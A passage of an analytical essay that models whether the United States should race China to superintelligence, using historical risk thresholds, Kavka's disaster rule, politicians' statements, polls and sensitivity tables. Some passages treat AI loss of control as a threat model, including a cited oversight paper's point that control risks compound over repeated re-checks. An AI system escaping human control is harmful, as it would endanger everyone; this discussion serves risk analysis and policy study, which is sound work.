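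Taken literally, this threshold implies a v very close to 1. If Germany was certain to win without the American bomb, and would not have endangered the atmosphere itself, a limit of three in a million puts v at 0.999997. If giving up the bomb would have raised Germany's chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, v is 0.99997. Someone who counted only living people probably would not have set such a strict limit. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 deaths on average, fewer than the war was causing every day. The limit makes more sense for someone who also cared about the people who would never be born.

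It is doubtful that Compton ever set this limit. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he makes the same remark about slavery but gives no number. He thought nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview really took place.

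Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he looked into Teller's idea at once and found it incredibly unlikely. Compton never saw that work, or Emil Konopinski's better, later calculations. Bethe had already written in the 1970s that there was never a probability of three in a million, because ignition was "simply impossible". The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calls the story apocryphal, gives it as three in 100,000.

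Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. A fusion fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the burning air loses it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air without heating it much. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately assumed that the nuclei fuse very easily. Even so, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Researchers made the missing measurements with an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the physicists had assumed.

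The report ends by calling for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites this ending as a sign that the first atomic test went ahead despite unresolved doubts. But the report is dated a year after the test, which took place in July 1945, and Bethe recalled being completely certain on the day of the test that the air would not burn. Häggström is still right that the measurements were missing at the time.

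The missing data matter because a calculation can't show that a risk is below three in a million unless the calculation itself is extremely reliable. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and one in ten of those mistakes hides a real danger, the risk is one in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit that Buck reported. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe in March 1946 that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

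A German bomb would have endangered the atmosphere as much as an American one. If Germany was going to test a bomb anyway, American restraint would not have made the world safer, and the rule for equal risks would have favoured going first. Compton's remark about slavery makes sense only if Germany could win the war without a bomb, or if its scientists would also have stopped. Those scientists had at least thought about the danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased to hear it. But Germany gave up on a bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

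With AI, the two sides' risks can differ because part of the danger depends on how carefully each side works. AI researchers also have no theory that would let them set an upper limit on the danger, as the physicists did by comparing two rates of energy flow. According to PC Gamer, the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of superintelligence.

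### Better red than dead

Once the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, people debated whether the West should keep its own. In 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that if the Soviet Union would not agree to controlled disarmament, he would favour the West disarming alone, even if that led to communist domination. Another philosopher, Sidney Hook, replied in the magazine *The New Leader*. He denied that survival was worth any sacrifice, and thought the West had the best chance of avoiding both war and surrender if it was prepared to fight. People soon reduced the dispute to the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red", which leave out how likely each disaster is.

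Douglas Lackey did consider likelihood in *Missiles and Morals* (1982). He compared three American policies: seeking nuclear superiority, keeping just enough weapons to retaliate, and giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. He assessed how likely each policy made an all-out nuclear war, a one-sided Soviet strike, and lesser Soviet aggression, and how much harm these outcomes would do to everyone, not just Americans. Disarmament would rule out an all-out nuclear war between the two countries, since only one would have nuclear weapons. Lackey judged that this benefit outweighed the greater danger of Soviet attack or bullying, and concluded that disarmament had the highest expected value.

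Gregory Kavka replied the following year, in *Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament*, that Lackey had understated the risks of disarmament. Kavka argued that if the Soviet Union no longer feared retaliation, it could threaten the United States with nuclear attack, and might carry out the threat if the Americans resisted.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this disagreement. Score peace with independence as 1, nuclear war as 0 and Soviet domination as v. Suppose that deterrence brings a 10 per cent chance of war and disarmament a 40 per cent chance of domination. Deterrence is worth 0.90, and disarmament is worth

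1 − 0.4(1 − v),

so disarmament is better if v is above 0.75. If domination is 80 per cent likely, disarmament is better only if v is above 0.875. Someone who thinks Soviet rule would be 0.8 times as good as independence should disarm in the first case and keep the weapons in the second.

Kavka doubted that anyone could supply such figures reliably. His earlier paper, *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), had proposed that when neither the probabilities nor the values of potential disasters are known with any precision, one should choose the option least likely to lead to a disaster of any kind. The rule requires only a judgement about which option is riskier, and Kavka limited it to disasters of roughly the same order of magnitude. He thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so by this rule the United States should keep its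 weapons.

Kavka's rule can contradict an expected-value calculation. With a 10 per cent chance of war, a 40 per cent chance of domination and a v of 0.9, disarmament has an expected value of 0.96 and deterrence 0.90, but the rule favours deterrence because war is less likely than domination. The rule leaves out how much worse one disaster is than the other, which is reasonable if the difference is small or nobody can tell. It is much less reasonable for someone who is sure that extinction is far worse than foreign rule.

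Applied to AI, the rule gives very different answers depending on what counts as a disaster. Suppose the United States is sure to win if it races, and China would run a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the United States ceded. If only loss of control is a disaster, the United States should race as long as its own risk is below 15 per cent. If Chinese domination is also a disaster, and a safe Chinese victory has a 25 per cent chance of leading to it, ceding brings disaster with a probability of

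0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.36,

and the limit on the American risk rises to 36 per cent. If a Chinese victory would certainly lead to domination, ceding is sure to end in disaster and no American risk short of certainty is too high. This is the same as setting v at 0, so anyone who uses Kavka's rule to avoid putting a value on a Chinese victory has in effect already chosen one. The rule is more useful for comparing a race with a joint pause. A pause that holds prevents both disasters while it lasts, so only the chance of it failing counts against it.

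In both the nuclear and AI debates, a country must weigh a catastrophe that would hit everyone against defeat by a rival, and it can refuse to take the risk alone or by agreement. But unilateral restraint achieves less with AI. Lackey's case depends on the fact that a disarmed country can't take part in a nuclear exchange, whereas a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would be just as deadly even if the United States had never built one.

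Deterrence also succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, whereas a state that wants to win with superintelligence has to switch it on. But the risk of deterrence recurs every year. A 1 per cent annual chance of war adds up to 33 per cent over 40 years, while a successful superintelligence might end the race for good. People who preferred communist rule to nuclear war could also hope that the regime would soften or fall, as it later did in the Soviet Union. A dictatorship that controlled a superintelligence might never fall, which is a reason to set v lower than Russell did.

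### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson stated his own limit in *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, during a year he spent working on safety at OpenAI. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true quantum theory of gravity or what came before the Big Bang. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

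Aaronson's 2 per cent is the risk he would accept to get the answers rather than go without them. No rival is involved, so the figure belongs in the formula for a joint pause, where it corresponds to an n of 0.98. He might well accept a higher risk to prevent a Chinese victory, or only a lower one for less than all the answers at once.

The 2 per cent was the highest risk Aaronson would accept, but many readers took it for his estimate of the danger. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished the two, but also put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent, about equal to his limit. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution", and gave AI a similar or even higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. One commenter on the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 per cent, which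 would mean stopping if Aaronson's limit is right.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every other company's models. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. The risks may not be independent, since surviving ten releases might show that control methods work. But later models will be more capable, so safe early releases are limited evidence that later ones will be safe.

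*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes a similar problem for a single developer. If people have to re-establish control over their AI at regular intervals, and any failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control shrinks exponentially. A 2 per cent risk every six months adds up to 33 per cent over ten years. A risk limit is therefore of little use unless it states the period or number of systems it covers. The winner's own risk in the break-even formula should cover the whole period after the victory.

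Häggström gives no exact limit of his own, but he puts it far above one in 10³⁰, a risk he would not bother about, and well below the present risk, which he judges to be more than 10 per cent. He notes that a limit of one in a million would still mean 8,000 deaths on average among today's eight billion people. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first. The example fits a company in a hurry better than a government in a race because, like Soares's unsafe bridge, it leaves out a rival who might take the same passengers across anyway.

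### What officials and executives would accept

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, warns that governments may accept a risk far above 2 per cent. It recalls the slogan "better dead than Red" and suggests that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If several powers did this, it would amount to a global game of Russian roulette. All three men oppose taking this gamble and are only predicting how officials might think.

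Officials would not need to believe the slogan to behave this way, since even a v of 0.95 justifies accepting a 19 per cent risk if China's risk is 15 per cent. The comparison with Russian roulette captures a danger that the break-even formula leaves out by assuming that the first builder decides the outcome. If three countries each build a superintelligence, and each runs an independent 20 per cent risk, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 49 per cent. The winner could prevent this added risk only if its advantage were decisive enough to stop the others.

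American leaders who want to develop AI faster rarely say how much risk they would accept. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing America's rivals. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

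These statements show how much the people who made them value winning, but they do not reveal a threshold. Someone who favours racing shows only that their threshold is above the risk they believe in. Trump dismisses the catastrophic scenarios, so his support for racing would be consistent with a threshold of 1 per cent or 90 per cent. He might want to stop immediately if he came to believe the risk was 5 per cent. Speaker Johnson's argument that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium does not reveal his threshold either.

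Vice President JD Vance was a little more forthcoming in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, he said he did not know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. This fear suggests a low v. But his doubt was about what China would do, so his answer is a reason against ceding and leaves room for a joint pause. He had seemed less open to a joint pause three months earlier, when he told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

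Elon Musk is one of the few leaders whose statements imply a number. At a conference in March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and said that the probable benefits outweighed the danger. If he meant this literally, he would accept a risk of at least 10 per cent, and perhaps 20, to have advanced AI rather than none, so his n is at most 0.9. He may still prefer a slower route to the same benefits, since he signed a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. His remark was not about China, so it gives no estimate of his v.

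In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei warned of both loss of control and a Chinese lead. He did not give a threshold, but the essay implies that he would trade some of the American lead for safety, though not all of it.

Someone could reasonably hold this position. Suppose that at full speed the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk of losing control if it wins. China's risk is also 20 per cent, whether or not it is racing, and v is 0.5. Racing at full speed is then worth 0.76 and ceding is worth 0.40. If a slower pace cuts the American risk to 15 per cent and the chance of winning to 85 per cent, it is worth 0.78, slightly more than racing at full speed. With the risk at 15 per cent, the slower pace remains better as long as the chance of winning stays above 80 per cent. Someone with these estimates would want to slow down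 but would strongly oppose dropping out.

It is also hard to infer a national threshold from Amodei's decision to keep leading a company that builds the technology he warns about. Other American companies would continue if Anthropic stopped, so he could think the risk is far too high for the world and still think Anthropic should not withdraw. A president deciding whether to stop the whole American industry would face a different choice.

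### What the public prefers

Häggström argues that ordinary informed consent cannot work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person has a veto, nobody can carry out any large project, and without vetoes, some people will bear the risk against their will. He would accept democratic consent instead, given in elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No country has held such an election, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute.

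A mid-2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked American voters about the trade-off between caution and speed in AI competition with China. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, *Time* reported that July. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose, so the wording probably increased its support.

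A second question in the same poll mentioned China by name. Half of the voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. This is good evidence that most voters did not favour an all-out race when they had another choice. But that other choice assumed the United States was strong enough to restrain every country, which is much more attractive than letting China win. The question did not cover what the United States should do if it could not stop China.

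In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. About four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When asked to choose, though, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if this meant weaker rules. The question did not mention China or the possibility of losing the lead, and people who wanted the rules may have been thinking of their personal data more than of extinction.

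None of these questions gave respondents a probability of losing control, so the answers can't show a break-even point. Two people could both choose the careful approach even if one would abandon the race at a 1 per cent risk and the other at 50 per cent. To find a person's v, a pollster could ask them to choose between a certain and safe Chinese victory and a gamble between an American victory and human extinction, and vary the odds. Many people would find the question absurd or offensive, and their answers might depend heavily on which odds they saw first.

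Polls that ask only whether AI should slow down are even less informative about people's views on the race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. This suggests that many Americans would welcome a prohibition. But a person who wants every country to wait may still want the United States to race if China refuses, and the survey's main question does not distinguish those people from the ones who would want the United States to stop even if China continued.

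## How far the answer moves when the inputs change

Polls don't reveal anyone's v, and nobody can measure how well Chinese engineers would control a superintelligence. A government can still work out how much its answer depends on these unknowns. If the United States is certain to win a race, its break-even risk against ceding is p* = 1 − v(1 − p_r):

| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Rival's risk 5% | Rival's risk 20% | Rival's risk 50% |
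|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 24% | 52.5% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 60% | 75% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 | None | None | None |

In the last row, racing is better whatever the racer's own misalignment risk. The thresholds in the first three rows range from 10 to 75 per cent, and many published estimates of the danger fall within that range, including Irving's 50 per cent and Williams's 70 per cent.

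Some thresholds appear twice because the formula multiplies v by the rival's chance of keeping control. An adviser with a v of 0.95 who puts the rival's risk at 20 per cent would stop racing at 24 per cent, and so would one with a v of 0.8 who puts it at 5 per cent. They agree only by coincidence, and if China's system turned out to be perfectly safe, the first adviser's threshold would fall to 5 per cent and the second's to 20 per cent.

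### Which input matters most

When v falls by 0.1, the threshold rises by a tenth of (1 − p_r), which is 8 percentage points if the rival's risk, p_r, is 20 per cent. When the rival's risk rises by 10 percentage points, the threshold rises by 10 × v points, which is also 8 if v is 0.8, so the two inputs matter equally on this test.

But the two countries' risks tend to rise together, so the extra risk worth accepting, (1 − v)(1 − p_r), is a better guide. If the rival's risk is 20 per cent, this extra risk is 4 percentage points when v is 0.95 and 40 when v is 0.5. If v is 0.8, raising the rival's risk from 5 to 50 per cent lowers the extra risk only from 19 points to 10.

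Take a government with an own risk of 25 per cent, a rival's risk of 20 per cent and a v of 0.8. Racing is worth 0.75 and ceding 0.64, so racing leads by 0.11. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Racing's lead over ceding |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.5 to 0.95 | +0.35 to −0.01 |
| Own risk minus the rival's | −5 to +30 points | +0.21 to −0.14 |
| Rival's risk, with own risk always 5 points higher | 5% to 50% | +0.14 to +0.05 |
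| Chance of winning, if China's risk is 25% when it wins a race | 100% to 60% | +0.11 to +0.05 |

Only changes to the first two inputs reverse the result. The ranking of the inputs depends on the range chosen for each, which is partly a matter of judgement. niplav's typical reader put the American risk 5 points below that of a China left alone, and 30 points is less than half the gap between Greenblatt's two extremes. For somebody who is sure that v lies between 0.75 and 0.85, haste matters more than v.

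### Easy and hard worlds

Both risks depend on how hard it is to align a superintelligence, which nobody knows. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy world, loss of control has a 1 per cent chance whoever builds the system. In the hard world, the chance is 95 per cent if the United States races and 90 per cent if it cedes. With v at 0.8,

racing = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.52

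ceding = 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.436.

Racing is clearly the better choice overall, even though it halves the chance of survival in the hard world. Almost all of the overall chance of survival comes from the easy world, where racing doesn't reduce safety and ensures that the preferred side wins. Ceding becomes better only if the government is at least 87 per cent sure that it is in the hard world. For the same reason, the government should mainly consider how bad a Chinese victory would be if alignment is easy. In this example, v in the easy world counts about ten times as much as v in the hard one.

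The result changes if there is also a middle world, where people can solve the problem but need time. Suppose all three worlds are equally likely, and in the middle one racing brings a 70 per cent risk and ceding 20. Then

racing = (0.99 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.45

ceding = 0.8 × (0.99 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.50.

Ceding is now better, and it stays better unless the risk from racing in the middle world is below 53 per cent. Ceding can therefore be better even if alignment isn't nearly hopeless. The case against racing is strongest if alignment is difficult and extra time would help a lot.

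*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, describes roughly this middle world. It calls alignment very hard but solvable, and suggests that the science might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, but that AIs doing the research could shorten that. If so, a few extra years with capable AI assistants could be very valuable.

Learning which world is the real one would also help. In the two-world example, a government that learned this in time would race in the easy world and cede in the hard one, raising the expected value from 0.52 to 0.535. The gain is small because ceding does so little good in the hard world. If both countries learned the answer and would then agree to a pause worth 0.9 in the hard world, the expected value would be 0.945. Soares hopes for something like this. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*,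 he doubts that the plan in *AI 2040* would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

### If the rival slows down too

So far, ceding has meant that China carries on. Suppose instead that American restraint has some chance of leading to Chinese restraint, and that mutual restraint is worth 0.9. With an own risk of 25 per cent and a rival's risk of 20, restraint is better than racing if the chance of a Chinese response is at least:

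| v | Value if China carries on | Chance of Chinese restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 83% |

niplav's model needed only 13 per cent, mainly because ceding was so close to racing there to begin with.

The evidence on how China would respond is mixed. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence,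 which would give them little reason to stop short of it.

How the United States presents its restraint may also matter. Chinese experts told Qi that American calls to slow down and American refusals to slow down are both meant to contain China. Slowing down while promising to stay ahead would probably strengthen that suspicion. The 42 per cent in the table is already demanding, and it is hard to see how a government could reach it without negotiating first.

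### Policies between racing and ceding

Few governments would choose only between racing at full speed and giving up. *AI 2040* considers five plans, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises. Plan A is a slowdown agreed with China. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time, and under Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D is a race, and Plan S shuts development down.

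A comparison that leaves out the middle options can give the wrong answer. Suppose that at full speed the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent risk of losing control if it does. A slower pace cuts the chance of winning to 75 per cent and the risk to 15 per cent. If China wins, its risk is 20 per cent in either case.

| v | Full speed | Slower pace | Ceding |
|---|---|---|---|
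| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | −0.40 |

If two advisers compared only full speed and ceding, one with a v of 0.95 would recommend ceding and one with a v of 0.8 would recommend full speed, although both should prefer the slower pace.

Roussel and colleagues expect a middle option to be rational only in a "Goldilocks-zone", under very specific circumstances. In this example the zone is wide, running from a v just below 0 to one just above 1, because the slower pace halves the risk. If the slower pace cut the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent, it would be best only for a v between 0.69 and 0.91. A government that wants to justify slowing down alone therefore needs evidence that its engineers would use the extra time to reduce the risk substantially.

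The answer also depends on how much the delay would reduce the American chance of winning. Parrack argues that the United States may lose little or no speed, because it has so much more computing power than China, and computing power increasingly substitutes for extra researchers as AI takes over more of the research. The argument could fail if China pooled its chips in one project and the United States couldn't, or if export controls broke down. Even then, the slower pace might still be better. At a v of 0.8, it remains better than full speed until the American chance of winning falls to 26 per cent, and at a v of 0.5, until it falls to 60 per cent.

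Sabotage would avoid the delay but could start a war. Suppose Plan B cut the American risk to 15 per cent and kept the chance of winning at 90 per cent. At a v of 0.8, it would be better than full speed only if the chance of a war as bad as loss of control were below 16 per cent, and better than the slower pace only if that chance were below 4 per cent.

Plan C depends on whether the winner spends its lead on safety work. If hurrying carries a 30 per cent risk and spending the lead would cut that to 15 per cent, a government with a v of 0.95 and a rival whose risk is 20 per cent should race only if the chance of the lead being spent is at least 40 per cent. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop China from evading export controls and copying American models. That would leave much more time for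 safety work than the present lead of six to nine months, but a long lead also makes it tempting to extend the lead further.

### How long an agreed slowdown should last

More delay is not always better, even with China's cooperation. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, explains why the plan does not call for a delay of decades. Agreements collapse, as the New START treaty on nuclear weapons did. He reports an estimate that either the United States or China could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which might give it a decisive lead after somewhat more than a decade. Waiting also prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

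*Five counterintuitive insights* cites a colleague's estimate that an agreement has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every year, and each year of safety work cuts an initial risk of 30 per cent by a fifth. If the agreement lasts as long as planned, the two countries build superintelligence together, and success is worth 1. If it collapses, the United States goes back to a race, which is worth 0.69, as before.

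| Planned length | Value if collapse does no extra harm | Value if collapse leads to a race worth only 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 6 years | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 10 years | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 20 years | 0.77 | 0.55 |

In the second column, any plan of three to ten years is much better than racing at once, but in the third, a ten-year plan is slightly worse than racing. The difference matters because countries may keep building chips during a slowdown, and a race that resumed with those chips would move faster and be harder to control. As a remedy, *AI 2040* proposes that the United States put its new data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own if the agreement failed.

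How well governments run the slowdown may matter even more than whether they have one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent after a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. If a great future is worth 1 and anything else 0, the first two figures are values of n. A state should then prefer the well-run slowdown to a race if its own risk is above 5 per cent, but the crude one only if that risk is above 50 per cent. Greenblatt, who is less worried about execution, thinks a partial or poorer version of the plan would still do a fair amount of good, as long as it kept strong verification and transparency. Nobody has ever run such a slowdown, so neither view rests on experience.

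### When v might be negative

Someone can think a Chinese victory would probably be tolerable and still fear a small chance of something worse than extinction. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that v is 0.8, and the rival's risk is 20 per cent. The threshold then depends heavily on the unlikely case:

| v in the other 20% of cases | Average v | Break-even own risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 49% |
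| −1 | 0.44 | 65% |
| −3 | 0.04 | 97% |
| −5 | −0.36 | None |

Her most likely v, 0.8, would have given her a threshold of 36 per cent. If the bad case is bad enough, she should race at any risk, even though she thinks v is probably positive. Using an average here is legitimate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an expected-value calculation can replace a complicated spread of outcomes with a single equivalent probability of a very good or catastrophic one. But the average is only as reliable as her guess about the future, and she could hardly defend −5 against someone who preferred −1.

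She could also easily take the wrong average. If she worked out a threshold for each case and capped it at 100 per cent, she would get 36 per cent in the likely case and 100 per cent in the bad case, which average 49 per cent when weighted by probability. That is the right answer if v is 0 in the bad case, but the cap gives the same average if v is −5, which is much worse.

Doubts about one's own side cause a different error, which is to average the ratios of the two victories' values instead of averaging the values first. Suppose an American victory would be worth 100 if democracy survived and 20 if it didn't, with equal odds, and a Chinese victory would be worth 50 either way. The ratio of the Chinese value to the American value, v, is then 0.5 or 2.5. The average of those is 1.5, which suggests that Americans should hope to lose. But an American victory is worth 60 on average, so the correct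 v is 50/60, or 0.83. With a rival's risk of 20 per cent, the threshold is 33 per cent.

Even without negative values, an average threshold can seem more informative than it is. Suppose someone considers every v from 0.5 to 0.95 and every level of rival risk from 5 to 50 per cent equally plausible. Her average threshold is 47 per cent. If her own risk is 25 per cent, it is below the threshold in 93 per cent of the combinations, so she can be fairly confident that racing beats ceding. If her own risk is 50 per cent, racing is better in 47 per cent of them, and a small change in either range would be enough to raise that above half.
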